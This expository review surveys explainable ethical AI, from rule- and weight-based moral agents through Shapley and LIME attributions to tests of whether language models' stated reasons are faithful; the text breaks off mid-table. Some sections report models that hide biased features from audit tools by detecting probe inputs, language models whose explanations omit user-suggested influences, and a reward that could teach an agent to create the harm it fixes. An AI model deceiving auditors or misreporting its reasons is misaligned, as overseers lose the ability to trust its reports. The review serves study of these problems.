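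The reason-based agent also overfitted. In a world with two bridges, it rescued people in 536 of the 537 episodes in which someone was in the water. When Dargasz moved the dangerous spot from the shore to one of the bridges, it rescued people in only 99 of 396 such episodes, because its rescue network kept steering it to the old spot. The rival's rescues fell from 877 out of 877 to 61 out of 791. The reason-based agent was easier to repair, since Dargasz had to retrain only the rescue network, whereas the rival needed a new reward and complete retraining. On a larger map with three bridges, calculating the rival's reward took longer than a two-hour limit, while the reason-based agent still worked well.

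The agent also always puts its duties before its job. In another test, the person in the water could not climb out but was in no danger of drowning. The agent took the shortest route to the person, although a slight detour would have let it deliver the parcel on the way.

### Reasons in a therapy assistant

*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* uses the same logic in its moral module but puts variables in the rules, so that one rule covers many cases. Its main example is an AI therapy assistant with two rules: protect any sensitive information X, and follow any wish X that the patient expresses. The second rule takes priority over the first.

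A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The patient's location is sensitive, so the module requires the assistant to protect it. This stops the assistant from getting help, and the assistant does nothing. The human adviser objects that the assistant should have reported the danger because the harm was foreseeable. The module adds a rule about reporting foreseeable harm and ranks it above privacy. If the same message arrived again, the module could fully explain why the assistant should report the danger, including the facts it recognised, the rules they triggered and the ranking that decided between those rules.

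Now suppose the patient adds, "please do not intervene in my plan!" The duty to report conflicts with the duty to follow the patient's wish, and the moral module doesn't rank them, so it permits both options and leaves the choice to the module that pursues the assistant's goals, which may be a neural network. That module might estimate how likely the patient is to go through with the plan, or whether an intervention would succeed. These considerations are morally important, but the moral module's explanation would list only the two conflicting duties, and the patient's family would want to know more.

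GRACE's designers could ask the adviser for the missing priority, but a fixed answer might be wrong for the next patient. The paper works through these cases by hand and leaves evaluating the quality of the justifications to later studies.

### Estimating weights from judged cases

Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit (2024), in *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, replace the priority order with numerical weights, so that several weak reasons can outweigh a strong one. They also include facts that change a reason's weight or cancel it, as the theft of a borrowed book cancels the reason to return it. In their example, your mother has given you a piece of cake and made you promise to eat it, and you can either eat it or give it to your niece.

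| Fact | What it does | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| You promised to eat the cake | Favours eating it | 2 |
| You would enjoy it | Favours eating it | 2 |
| Your niece is hungry | Favours giving it to her | 3 |
| She would enjoy it | Favours giving it to her | 2 |
| She stole a toy today | Counts against giving it to her | 3 |
| She regrets the theft | Weakens the reason about the theft | 2 |
| Your mother releases you from the promise | Cancels the promise | 3 |

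Without the last two facts, eating the cake scores 2 + 2 = 4 and giving it away scores 3 + 2 − 3 = 2, so you should eat it. With them, the promise counts for nothing and the theft for only 1. Eating the cake then scores 2 and giving it away scores 3 + 2 − 1 = 4, so you should give it to your niece. With only one of the two facts, the options would tie. A full explanation therefore has to mention both the regret and the release, although neither is itself a reason to give your niece the cake.

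Alcaraz and colleagues made up these weights. To estimate weights from cases, they use a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. It works as follows:

1. Start with ten candidate lists of weights, all set to 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 5.
2. Score each list by the number of judged cases in which it gives the correct set of permissible options.
3. Keep the better lists, and replace others with new lists that combine parts of two parents.
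4. Change a weight at random here and there, and repeat for up to 100 generations.

People have to specify which facts matter and whether they count for or against an option, because the search algorithm only sets the numerical values.

Alcaraz and colleagues tested the method on artificial cases. They generated random networks of considerations with known weights, used the weights to work out the correct verdicts, and then hid the weights. The algorithm learned from 200 cases and predicted the verdicts in 300 others. It was right about 90% of the time with 50 considerations and well over 80% with 100. Accuracy stayed between 90% and 95% even when each training case had a 40% chance of having its verdict replaced with a random one. GenEth, by contrast, needs people to resolve contradictions between cases before it can learn from them.

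Part of this success came from the model's structure. When Alcaraz and colleagues gave every consideration the same weight instead of learning the weights, the model still got 62% to 73% of verdicts right, depending on the formula for combining weights. They say that estimating the weights well adds 30 to 40 percentage points, but their own figures suggest 22 to 28.

In *From Metaethics to Machine Decisions*, Streit (2024) bases an artificial moral agent on a weighing model of this kind and tests the agent for accuracy and robustness.

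### When a learned weight is right and when it merely fits

Since different reasons can produce the same verdicts, learned weights can predict well and still be wrong. Suppose that in every training case the niece is both hungry and sure to enjoy the cake. Weights of 3 for hunger and 2 for enjoyment would fit, but so would 5 and 0, or 0 and 5, because only the total affects the verdict. Depending on how a random search ended, the agent might explain that it gave her the cake because she was hungry, or because she would enjoy it.

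Sometimes the cases show which reason outweighs another, but not by how much. If hunger always beats a promise, weights of 3 and 2 fit the cases, and so do weights of 5 and 1. But if your own enjoyment, with a weight of 2, is added to the promise as a reason to eat the cake, you should eat it under the first set of weights (4 against 3) and give it away under the second (3 against 5). If the agent adds up reasons, doubling every weight leaves all the verdicts unchanged, so only the relative sizes of the weights matter.

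In one experiment, Alcaraz and colleagues compared four formulas for combining the weights of reasons, testing each on cases generated with its own formula and with the other three. On cases generated by simple addition, a learner that also used addition was right 90.3% of the time, while learners that used the other three formulas were right between 92.7% and 93.3% of the time. Alcaraz and colleagues conclude that designers of a practical tool need not worry much about choosing the right formula. But the result also makes predictive accuracy poor evidence that an agent's explanation is correct, because agents with a false account of how the reasons combined did at least as well as one with the true account. Alcaraz and colleagues generated the true weights themselves, but reported only how often the verdicts matched, not how close the estimated weights came to the true ones.

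Whether a weight is right also depends on what it is supposed to represent. It always describes the agent's own calculation correctly, because the agent uses that number. It describes the judges' reasons correctly only if the cases rule out the alternatives and the list of considerations is complete. If the judges cared about the niece's age and nobody listed it, the algorithm would shift the influence of age onto listed facts that tend to accompany it. The weight can reflect what really matters morally only as well as the judges do. The random errors in the experiment largely cancelled out, but a consistent bias against promises would not, and the algorithm would give promises too low a weight.

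Developers could reduce the problem by running the search many times. If hunger outweighs the promise in every list that fits the cases well, the agent has good grounds for saying so. If the lists differ on this, developers should find a case where they give different verdicts and ask the judges about it.

### An agent that revises its own values

In all these designs, people provide the reasons or the verdicts. Campolo's essay *Free agents* argues that even an agent that perfectly follows its designer's moral rules acts on the designer's understanding of good and bad, not its own. Campolo proposes an agent that starts with its designer's values and changes them by reasoning.

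The agent builds a map of possible states of the world and the actions that lead from one state to another. Each state has a number for how desirable it is, and the agent tends to move towards states with higher numbers. It also learns to perform mental actions, such as copying information into a workspace, changing it there and comparing it with memories. At first it learns to reason because reasoning helps it reach the states it already values. But a sequence of mental actions can also change the states' numbers. Campolo compares this to a philosopher whose views about value change as she learns more about ethics, or a new atheist who stops valuing prayer.

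An explanation from such an agent would need to cover both the state it was trying to bring about and why it valued that state. For example, a care robot might begin by valuing every dose its patient takes, then work out that doses matter only because they keep her healthy. If it later let her skip a vitamin pill she could safely miss, a faithful explanation would include that change in what it valued.

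It is hard to establish that reasoning caused a change in values. Campolo suggests asking a language model to give sentences moral scores, prompting it to reason, and then asking it to score them again. Campolo acknowledges that a change in scores would not be enough, because something other than independent reasoning might have caused it.

In a later model, Campolo treats action as the result of several forces, such as reflexes, habits, emotions and the agent's judgment of what is worth doing. Each force pushes towards each available action by some amount. The agent adds up the pushes and takes the action with the highest total. Here is an example with invented numbers, in which a care robot chooses between warning a patient who has refused her medicine and notifying an overseer at once:

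| Force | Warn | Notify |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment that a warning respects her more | 3 | 2 |
| Habit of warning, left over from training | 4 | 1 |
| Alarm about the missed dose | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | **7** | **5** |

The robot warns her. If someone asks why, it cites respect, which it sincerely endorses and which did push towards a warning. But it would still have warned her without that judgment, by 4 to 3, whereas without the habit it would have notified the overseer, by 4 to 3. The robot's answer therefore leaves out the habit, which changed the outcome.

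By Campolo's criterion, reasoning is the main cause of an action if the agent would have acted differently without it, and removing any other single force would not have changed the action. By the same test, habit was the main cause here. The test finds no main cause when two forces are each strong enough to produce the action on their own. If judgment and habit each added 3 to warning and nothing to notifying, and alarm added 2 to notifying, the robot would still give a warning if either judgment or habit were removed. Neither would count as the main cause, just as neither death alone made the difference when pulling a lever would kill two people.

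Campolo expects that an agent capable of general reasoning will eventually notice these forces and prefer to let reasoning guide it. On Campolo's account, the agent would then no longer be what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called a wanton, a creature with no preference about which of its desires moves it. But unless the robot can also weaken its habit, this preference won't change the totals in the table, and the robot will go on citing a judgment that did not determine what it did.

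Campolo's proposal also assumes that agents of a certain kind, once they have learned and reasoned enough, will agree that reducing suffering and promoting wellbeing are among the things most worth doing. Many philosophers would reject this assumption. Agreement among humans is weak evidence for it, because humans share evolved feelings such as empathy that a machine may lack. A language model that came to the same conclusion might only be repeating its training text. If the assumption is false, an agent that rewrites its own values could end up with dangerous ones and still explain them accurately.

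The design is also open to doubt because it assigns values to states, so it can count a broken promise as bad in itself only if its description of a state includes how that state came about. More fundamentally, Campolo has not specified how reasoning changes the values. According to a note added to the essay in 2025, the original model leaves many details open. The later model has no formal account of reasoning either. Nobody can yet check whether such an agent's explanations are faithful, because there is no definite procedure to compare them with.

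### Do explicit reasons make explanations faithful?

Dargasz's agent follows a definite procedure. If it reports that rescue was binding because someone was in the water and rescue had priority, the report can be read directly from the rules that selected the duty, which is an advantage over an agent trained on a single reward. But the rules are only the middle part of the process, between detecting the person in the water and moving the robot.

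In the bridge experiments, detection was perfect because the simulation supplied a list of the morally relevant facts. A real robot would need cameras and probably a neural network to interpret the images. If the network misclassified a person on the bridge as a shadow, the robot would not apply its rule against pushing. It could truthfully report that it had no reason to stop, and the report would not reveal the error. A therapy assistant has a harder task because it must decide whether a vague remark about being tired of everything amounts to foreseeable harm. The explanation "I reported a foreseeable risk" would be faithful to its rules but would not show which words led it to classify the remark as a risk.

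The networks that carry out a duty can also fail without the reasons showing it. In one experiment, a person always stood on the left-hand of two bridges, and the shield learned to keep the agent off that bridge. Dargasz then moved the person to the right-hand bridge. The agent crossed there and pushed someone in 438 of 1,000 episodes, without once detecting a conflict between its duties. The network behind the shield had failed to recognise the danger; no rescue had overridden the duty not to push. An explanation taken from the rules would have cited that duty even though the agent was violating it.

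Even when the networks work as intended, the name of a duty can mislead. Dargasz's judge understood "do not push" to mean staying off the bridge while anyone else was on it, but the network had learned from a penalty for actual pushes, so it let the agent walk right up to people. The judge understood "rescue" to mean helping whoever fell in first, but the rescue network sent the agent to the nearest person, who was sometimes someone the agent had just pushed in. Dargasz warns that a reward for each rescue could have taught the agent to push people in so that it could rescue them. The agent's rules would have been just as sound, and it could still have said that it was fulfilling its duty to rescue.

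Dargasz suggests making the agent more flexible by letting designers set a threshold at which a rescue counts as good enough, so that waiting for the bridge to clear would satisfy both duties. The agent would then detect no conflict and report that it was obeying both rules. That report would mislead someone who thinks rescuing means hurrying, unless the agent also disclosed the threshold.

Developers can check whether the networks match the rules, at least in a small world. In the original bridge simulation, Dargasz examined the risk scores behind the shield and found that they exceeded 0.8 for exactly those moves onto a bridge square with someone on it. In that world, the agent could accurately explain that it had stopped because a person was in front of it. The two-bridge experiment shows that moving one person can make such an explanation false, so developers would have to repeat the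 check whenever the agent's surroundings change.

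## Explanations computed after the decision

Dargasz could check the network behind the robot's shield against a rule people could read. Many agents contain no such rule. A trained policy may be a single neural network with no part that represents a promise or a harm. Researchers who want to know which features mattered must then use a separate method to build an after-the-fact explanation. Most of these methods feed the agent altered versions of the case and record how its output changes.

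### Sharing credit among features

Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players. To explain a decision, the features take the place of the players. The method needs a function v(C), which gives the agent's output when it knows only the features in the set C. It adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and notes how much the output changes when each one arrives. A feature's Shapley value is its average change:

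φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

The sum runs over every set C that leaves out feature i, and n is the number of features. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in C come before i. The result is one number per feature, positive if the feature raised the output and negative if it lowered it.

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates the Shapley value formula with a parliament of 100 members. Parties A and B have 49 seats each and party C has 2. Any two parties can pass a law together but none can alone, so each gets a Shapley value of 1/3, despite the difference in size.

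Shapley proved that only this division meets four conditions: the credits add up to the total change in output, players who always make the same difference get equal credit, a player who never makes a difference gets none, and when two games are combined, each player's credit is the same combination of its credits in the two games.

For a learning agent, the output can be the probability of choosing a certain action. But a policy covers only situations in which the agent knows every feature, so someone has to decide what it would do with less information. Beechey and colleagues imagine a car that turns right at a junction where a sign shows the direction and distance to its destination. If the car would choose at random without the direction, the direction gets all the credit, 0.5, and the distance gets 0. If the distance alone would also have been enough to make the car turn right, each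 gets 0.25, even though the car's behavior at the junction is the same.

There are two common ways to fill in the missing features. Beechey and colleagues mostly average over the situations the agent encounters that share the known features. This keeps the cases realistic, but it can credit a feature the agent never uses if that feature correlates with one it does use. The alternative is to fill in the missing features without regard to the known ones. An unused feature then always gets zero credit, but the agent has to respond to combinations that could never occur.

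If the hiring system that rejected April used only her zip code, the realistic method could attribute part of the rejection to her race, while the alternative would attribute none of it to her race. Herbert would have reason to want both answers, because the first shows what information influenced the recommendation and the second shows which entries in the application the program used.

Exact calculation soon becomes impractical as the number of features grows. Ten features have 1,024 possible sets, and twenty have more than a million. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a faster approximation that can also keep up with an agent whose behaviour is still changing.

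### A promise made under duress

Shapley values can mislead even when the calculation is exact and uses the right features. Suppose an agent assigns a value of 1 to keeping a promise that was made freely and 0 to keeping one made under duress. It also assigns 0 to duress without a promise. In this case, there is a promise, and it was made under duress.

| Order in which the features arrive | Change from the promise | Change from the duress |
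|---|---|---|
| Promise, then duress | +1 | −1 |
| Duress, then promise | 0 | 0 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **+0.5** | **−0.5** |

The promise gets a credit of 0.5, although in this agent's procedure a promise made under duress gives no reason at all. A listener would probably conclude that the promise counted for something and that an equal opposing reason cancelled it out.

That conclusion would be right for an agent that gives every promise a weight of 0.5 and, in this case, counts an inconvenience with a weight of 0.5 against keeping it. This second agent's Shapley values are also +0.5 and −0.5, but if the promise had never existed, its total would fall to −0.5, while the first agent's would stay at 0. Holists distinguish a disabled reason from an outweighed one, but the Shapley values are the same in both cases.

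The scores are a correct average, but half of that average comes from an order in which the promise is added before the duress. They also depend on a comparison with a case that has neither promise nor duress. If the comparison is with a promise made freely, the promise gets 0 and the duress gets −1, which describes the agent much better. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every method of this kind depends on such choices, that its results mean nothing without them, and that researchers should report them along with the scores. In this example, though, a researcher would need to understand how duress works to know which comparison to choose.

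Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, offers a more direct remedy by comparing a feature's effect on its own with its effect in context. The promise has an effect of 1 on its own and 0 when there is duress. By Oh's rules it is "gated", meaning something else has switched it off. The duress has no effect on its own and an effect of −1 alongside the promise, so it is "amplified". Together, the labels come close to the explanation a person would give, and they indicate each reason's role, as Baum and colleagues wanted.

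The problem is common in ordinary data. Across eight real datasets, Oh found that 45% to 57% of pairs of features with nearly identical Shapley values had different labels.

### Simple models that imitate the agent

A surrogate model is a simple, readable model that researchers build to reproduce a complicated agent's outputs. LIME, one of the most widely used attribution methods, builds a new surrogate for each decision. It makes many altered copies of the case, collects the agent's output for each one, gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and fits a linear formula to the results. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, express this as choosing the formula g that minimises

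Σ π(x′) [f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g)

Here f is the agent's model, x′ is an altered copy, π is its weight and Ω is a penalty for complexity. The coefficients of g are the explanation. SHAP, the standard software for Shapley values, can estimate them by solving the same problem with different weights.

A linear formula adds its terms, so it can't represent one fact cancelling another. If it were fitted to the four combinations of promise and duress, with each combination weighted equally, it would again give +0.5 and −0.5. A decision tree could represent the cancellation by checking for duress first, and checking for a promise only if there was none.

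In *A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour*, Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues used a decision tree to explain the behaviour of unmanned boats. Ten simulated missions produced 5,056 records, each containing five facts about the boat's state, such as its current objective and whether it had found an obstacle. The tree learned to predict from these facts which of six behaviours the boat was performing, such as surveying or avoiding an obstacle. Another program estimated how much each fact contributed to the prediction and turned the result into a sentence.

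The tree was right 89.8% of the time in simulation and 99% of the time in a trial on the Charles River in Boston, although the trial left out one behaviour that the tree had sometimes confused with others. When the tree is wrong, so is the explanation. In one scenario, the tree predicted that a boat was still travelling when it had already started its survey, so the system reported that the boat was moving towards the area. Gavriilidis and colleagues suspect that the tree lacked some internal state that the boat's own software used.

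That error was easy to spot because anyone could see what the boat was doing. It is harder to notice when a surrogate predicts the right behaviour from the wrong facts, as could happen in Herbert's case. The Shapley values in this system can't reveal such a mistake because they describe the tree's predictions, not the boat's software.

### Splitting a learned value into parts

Many reinforcement learning agents estimate the value of an action as the total reward they expect after taking it. If designers define the reward as a sum, they can split that estimate in the same way:

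Q(s, a) = Q_task(s, a) + Q_harm(s, a)

Here s is the situation and a is the action. Designers supply a separate reward for each part, and the agent learns to predict the total reward for each part. It then adds the predictions and takes the action with the highest sum. Suppose a delivery drone can fly over a playground or take a longer route around it. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Route | Task | Harm | Total |
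|---|---|---|---|
| Over the playground | 10 | −5 | 5 |
| Around it | 7 | −1 | 6 |
| Advantage of going around | −3 | +4 | +1 |

The drone goes around, and it can explain that the lower expected harm outweighed the delay. Splitting the reward shows how much each consideration contributed, which the single reward that Knoks and Slavkovik criticised does not.

The parts add up only if they all predict outcomes under the same future behaviour. If the task estimate were calculated for a drone that would later ignore safety, and the harm estimate for one that would be careful, their sum would not describe any real policy. The explanation is also faithful only if the drone uses these estimates to choose. An analyst could train separate predictors of delay and harm for a drone that chose its route in some other way, but they would forecast the results of the choice without explaining it. Beechey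 and colleagues similarly distinguish explaining an agent's behaviour from explaining predictions about it.

Even a faithful split leaves out a good deal. "Harm" covers only what the designers penalised, so if they counted collisions but not frightened children, the risk of frightening children did not affect the decision. The −5 also doesn't show what made the drone expect harm over the playground. An analyst would need to apply an attribution method to the harm estimate to find out.

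### When methods disagree

Different methods often give different explanations of the same decision. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, show four explanations of one neural network's prediction that a patient has diabetes. One method ranks a measure of family history as most important. SHAP ranks glucose first and counts the patient's body-mass index against the diagnosis, whereas LIME and another method count it in favour.

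In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of the data scientists interviewed reported encountering conflicts between explanation methods in their daily work. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median correlation between two methods' feature rankings was below 0.5. Methods can also mostly agree on which features matter most but rank them differently. In a study of credit risk, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features, but the feature ranked first by LIME, whether the applicant owned a home, was ranked eleventh by SHAP.

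Some of the variation is due to chance, because both LIME and the common version of SHAP sample altered cases at random. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) points out that running either method twice on an unchanged case therefore gives different scores. Researchers can reduce this variation by taking more samples. The remaining disagreement often arises because the methods compute different quantities, and Sarpong and Commey think it is usually a mistake to ask which of them is correct.

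Their point is mathematically sound, but it doesn't help someone who has to act on the explanation. A feature-based explanation should at least get right whether a feature counted for or against a decision. If a patient's refusal counts against a warning under one method and in favour of it under another, her family can't use either result until somebody explains what each number measures. Agreement between two methods is only weak evidence that they are right, because both can share the same faulty assumption.

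### Hiding a biased feature

Slack and colleagues showed that a dishonest developer could exploit LIME and SHAP. Both methods depend on altered cases, many of which look nothing like real ones. The developer can therefore build a model that detects these artificial cases and gives harmless answers to them, while discriminating against real people.

Slack and colleagues built such models for three datasets, including COMPAS, which contains the records of 6,172 criminal defendants. The original model classified defendants as high-risk purely by race. When the disguise relied on a single irrelevant feature, LIME ranked that feature first for every defendant tested, and SHAP shifted the credit away from race for 84% of them.

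Hiding a model's bias worked better against LIME than against SHAP. The models built to fool LIME always made the same decisions on real cases as the biased originals. Those built to fool SHAP matched the originals on only 75% to 91% of real cases, depending on the dataset, so the developer would have had to give up some of the intended discrimination.

In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) repeated the COMPAS experiment with nearly identical results, then tested a defence that multiplies each feature's LIME and SHAP scores together. The combination detected the bias in conditions where the separate methods missed it. But they tested it only against models designed to fool LIME or SHAP, and a developer who expected the combination could design a model to fool it too.

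Rawal and colleagues propose a check called AXE, which uses only real cases. It takes the feature that an explanation ranks first, finds the cases most similar on that feature, and tests whether the model's outputs for those cases predict its output for the case being explained. In ten tests with disguised models, AXE always scored the true explanation above the false ones. Of two older checks that rely on altered cases, one failed three times and the other seven.

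AXE measures how well a feature predicts the output, and a feature can predict it without causing it. If nearly everyone in each zip code belonged to the same racial group, zip code would score almost as well as race, whichever one the model used. The disguised models also relied on a single feature, which is easier to identify than the several reasons an agent might weigh. More generally, the survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports proofs that developers can still disguise unfair models when auditors rely on after-the-fact explanations without inspecting the model itself.

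These methods could give misleading results even if the agent's developer is honest. To measure the effect of a patient's refusal, a method might create a case in which she refused medicine that nobody had offered. Training would not have included such a case, so the agent's response could be almost anything, but it would still affect the score.

### Simulating what else could have happened

One way to avoid impossible cases is to let a simulator produce the alternatives. Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, do this with a system called CEMA, which they tested on a simulated self-driving car. In one scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the car and slows down, and the car changes lanes. To explain why, CEMA takes the following steps:

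1. Go back to a moment before the lane change.
2. Simulate 100 ways the traffic could have developed from there, using a model of how the vehicles behave.
3. Record what the other vehicles did in each simulation, whether the car changed lanes, and how it scored on each part of its reward, such as travel time and collisions.
4. Compare the average rewards with and without the lane change to find its purpose.
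5. Fit a simple model that predicts the lane change from the vehicles' movements to find what prompted it.

CEMA's answer is that changing lanes will decrease the time to the goal. If the passenger asks why, its answer is that the other vehicle will be slower. The comparison of rewards resembles the split in the drone example, but the rewards come from simulated journeys, not the agent's own estimates. The passenger can also ask what would have happened if the other vehicle had not changed lanes, and the answer is that the car would have gone straight.

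In all four scenarios, CEMA's explanations matched those of the researchers who designed the car's planner. This is better evidence than the approval of ordinary users, since the designers knew how the planner worked. The main causes CEMA identified also stayed the same when Gyevnar and colleagues ran fewer simulations or made the predictions about other drivers less accurate.

They also ran a study in which 200 people rated CEMA's explanations at least as highly as the best ones written by other participants. The raters' trust in self-driving cars rose slightly after they read explanations. These results concern plausibility. Several participants commented that they would prefer a more cautious car, which is a complaint about the decision rather than its explanation.

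CEMA's method has two weaknesses that matter more for ethics than for traffic. Its last step looks for correlations across the simulations, so it could mistake a movement that tends to accompany the real cause for the cause itself. CEMA also can identify only causes that vary after the moment at which the simulations start. If a care robot kept a promise it had made the week before, the promise would be present in every simulation, and CEMA would not identify it as a cause. To detect its effect, someone would have to think of simulating a past in which the robot had made no promise.

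### Whether to use opaque models at all

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining opaque models for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones instead. Slack and colleagues summarise her argument as saying that after-the-fact explanations need not be faithful to the model, and that they present correlations rather than information about the original computation. The boat that had already started its survey illustrates the danger. An explanation that matches the model only most of the time is wrong in some cases, and the user can't tell which. If a readable model could match the opaque one every time, the opaque one would be unnecessary.

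Gyevnar and colleagues give the usual reason for explaining AI models from the outside. The models have become so complex that it is often infeasible to explain them by examining how they work. Gyevnar and colleagues are not addressing Rudin, and their reason would answer Rudin only if no readable model could do the job, because the difficulty of understanding a model is not in itself a reason to use it.

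The experiments in this field give that premise little support. Gavriilidis and colleagues were explaining a deterministic program, and on their data a decision tree predicted its behaviour about as well as a neural network did (89.8% against 89.9%). CEMA explained a planner that its designers named as interpretable and built from separate parts, such as one for predicting other drivers' goals and one for choosing a manoeuvre. For a decision like Herbert's, which depends on a few dozen recorded facts, Rudin's advice seems right unless someone shows that the readable models are clearly worse.

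The reply is stronger for an agent that has to interpret camera images or a patient's vague message. Designers can still keep the moral rules readable, as Dargasz did, but the network that interprets this input stays opaque. Designers have to rely on imperfect explanations of that network, limit what the agent may do, or give some of its decisions to people.

### Sharing moral decisions with firefighters

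*Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2025) tested how explanations affect people when an agent allocates decisions in this way. In the study, 72 participants supervised a simulated firefighting robot that searched 14 offices for victims. The robot repeatedly faced morally difficult choices, such as whether to send firefighters into a burning building. For each choice, it predicted how morally sensitive the situation was and either made the decision itself or left it to the participant, who could overrule this allocation.

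The predictions came from formulas that Verhagen and colleagues had fitted to people's ratings of similar situations. For sending in firefighters to rescue someone, the formula was:

Sensitivity = 6.47 − 0.05 × (minutes before the building may collapse) − 1.91 (if the temperature is below the safety limit) − 0.48 (if the victim is near the source of the fire)

With 40 minutes left, a high temperature and a victim far from the source, the sensitivity is 4.47. Every participant worked with two versions of the robot. The less autonomous version handed over any decision with a sensitivity above 3.5, so it would pass this one to the participant. The other handed over only those above 5, so it would make this decision itself.

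All participants saw the predicted sensitivity. One group saw only that, another also saw Shapley values showing how much each feature had raised or lowered the prediction, and a third also saw the possible good and bad consequences of each option. The explanations therefore concerned who should decide rather than which option was right.

People who saw consequences overruled the robot more often than the other groups, mainly by taking decisions themselves. With the more autonomous robot, the gap widened once the sensitivity passed 4.1. Showing feature contributions made no significant difference compared with adding no information. Neither type of explanation significantly changed people's trust in the robot's competence or morals, or a combined score for their meaningful control over it.

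The robot's autonomy affected participants more broadly. They had more moral trust in the less autonomous version, agreed with it more and had more control over it. That version left 71% of decisions to them and the more autonomous one left 19%, but only 53% of participants noticed any difference between the two. With the more autonomous robot, participants stepped in for only 27% of the decisions that Verhagen and colleagues thought a person should make.

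Verhagen and colleagues conclude that seeing the consequences led people to take on more moral responsibility. Interviews with 22 participants give this some support. Those who had seen feature contributions or consequences sometimes cited human control and responsibility as a reason for taking over, while those who had seen neither did not. But the effect on behaviour was small, and people who took over more decisions did not rescue more victims. Most participants were under 35, and all came from the university or the researchers' personal contacts, so professional firefighters might respond differently.

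The Shapley values were an unusually faithful explanation, since the robot decided who should choose by adding up those features. The lists of consequences played no part in the robot's calculation. Verhagen and colleagues had written them by hand before the experiment. The lists prompted people to step in because they described what was at stake. A participant deciding whether to send someone into a fire may need to know that more urgently than how the robot computed its score. An agent could provide both, as long as it did not present the consequences as the reasons for its decision.

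## Testing a language model's stated reasons by changing the case

An attribution method gives each feature a number, whereas a language model, when asked, can describe the role and strength of each reason in sentences, as Baum and colleagues wanted. But the model produces these explanations the same way it produces any other text, so they may sound right without being accurate. Researchers can check them by changing the case.

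In the basic test, a researcher asks a model for a verdict and its reasons, changes a feature of the case, and asks again in a fresh conversation. The researcher then checks whether the new verdict fits the original reasons. Suppose a model advises a nurse to stop urging a patient to take her medicine, and cites the patient's refusal. If it gives the same advice about a patient who hasn't refused, the refusal may have had no influence. If its advice changes when the patient is a man, the patient's sex had an influence that the model didn't report. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) calls an explanation unsound if it cites something that had no influence on the verdict, and incomplete if it leaves out something that did.

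The test is better at detecting that an explanation is incomplete than that a cited reason is false. A cited reason can be genuine even if removing it changes nothing, because another reason may have been enough on its own. If pulling a lever would kill two people, for example, either death may be enough reason not to pull it. But if the researcher changes only the patient's sex, and the advice keeps changing with it when both questions are repeated, then sex affected the advice, and an explanation that doesn't mention it is incomplete.

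### Influences the model doesn't mention

Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave the founding demonstration with modern language models in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They inserted text into questions to suggest a particular answer. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), the suggestion significantly shifted the models' answers, but their written reasoning did not mention it. Turpin and colleagues also adapted a set of questions about social bias. Each question describes two people in an ambiguous situation, adds some weak evidence about them, and asks something that the description can't settle. Some models chose by stereotype and cited the weak evidence as their reason.

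Moral verdicts are open to the same influence. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Each model judged each post ten times with the user's opinion added and ten times without it. For each model, they collected 150 cases in which adding the opinion made the verdict that agreed with it at least 50 percentage points more common. They then asked the model why it had reached its verdict. Qwen3-8B cited the user's opinion in 1% of these cases, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B never did.

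Karvonen and colleagues also showed the conversations to a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, which named the user's opinion as the cause every time. But it did the same in 150 other cases where the opinion had made little or no difference, so reading the conversation was not enough to tell when the opinion had mattered.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) objects that newer models increasingly resist planted suggestions. If a model ignores the suggestion, the tester learns nothing about its explanations. The tester also has to guess in advance which influence to look for.

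### Comparing influence with mentions

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) test every feature they can identify in a question. In their opening example, GPT-3.5 chooses between two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman in 74 of 100 trials. Traits and skills appeared in 85% of its explanations, age in 62%, and gender in none. Matton and colleagues then swapped the genders and changed nothing else. The model now chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time, and gender still never appeared in its explanations.

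Their method gives each feature two numbers. To find a feature's effect, another language model rewrites the question so that the feature is different or missing, and researchers measure how far the answers shift. The second number is how often the model's explanations present the feature as an influence:

effect(C) = average of D(answers after changing C ‖ original answers)

cited(C) = share of explanations that present C as an influence

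faithfulness = correlation between effect(C) and cited(C) across the features

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The correlation is 1 if the two numbers rise and fall together perfectly, and negative if the model tends to cite the features that matter least. Matton and colleagues collected 50 answers to each version of a question and used a statistical model to pool information across questions.

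One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements, and the rich man double-checks the oven. The models must say which man is generally incompetent, or that this is undetermined.

| Feature | GPT-3.5: effect | Cited | GPT-4o: effect | Cited | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: effect | Cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
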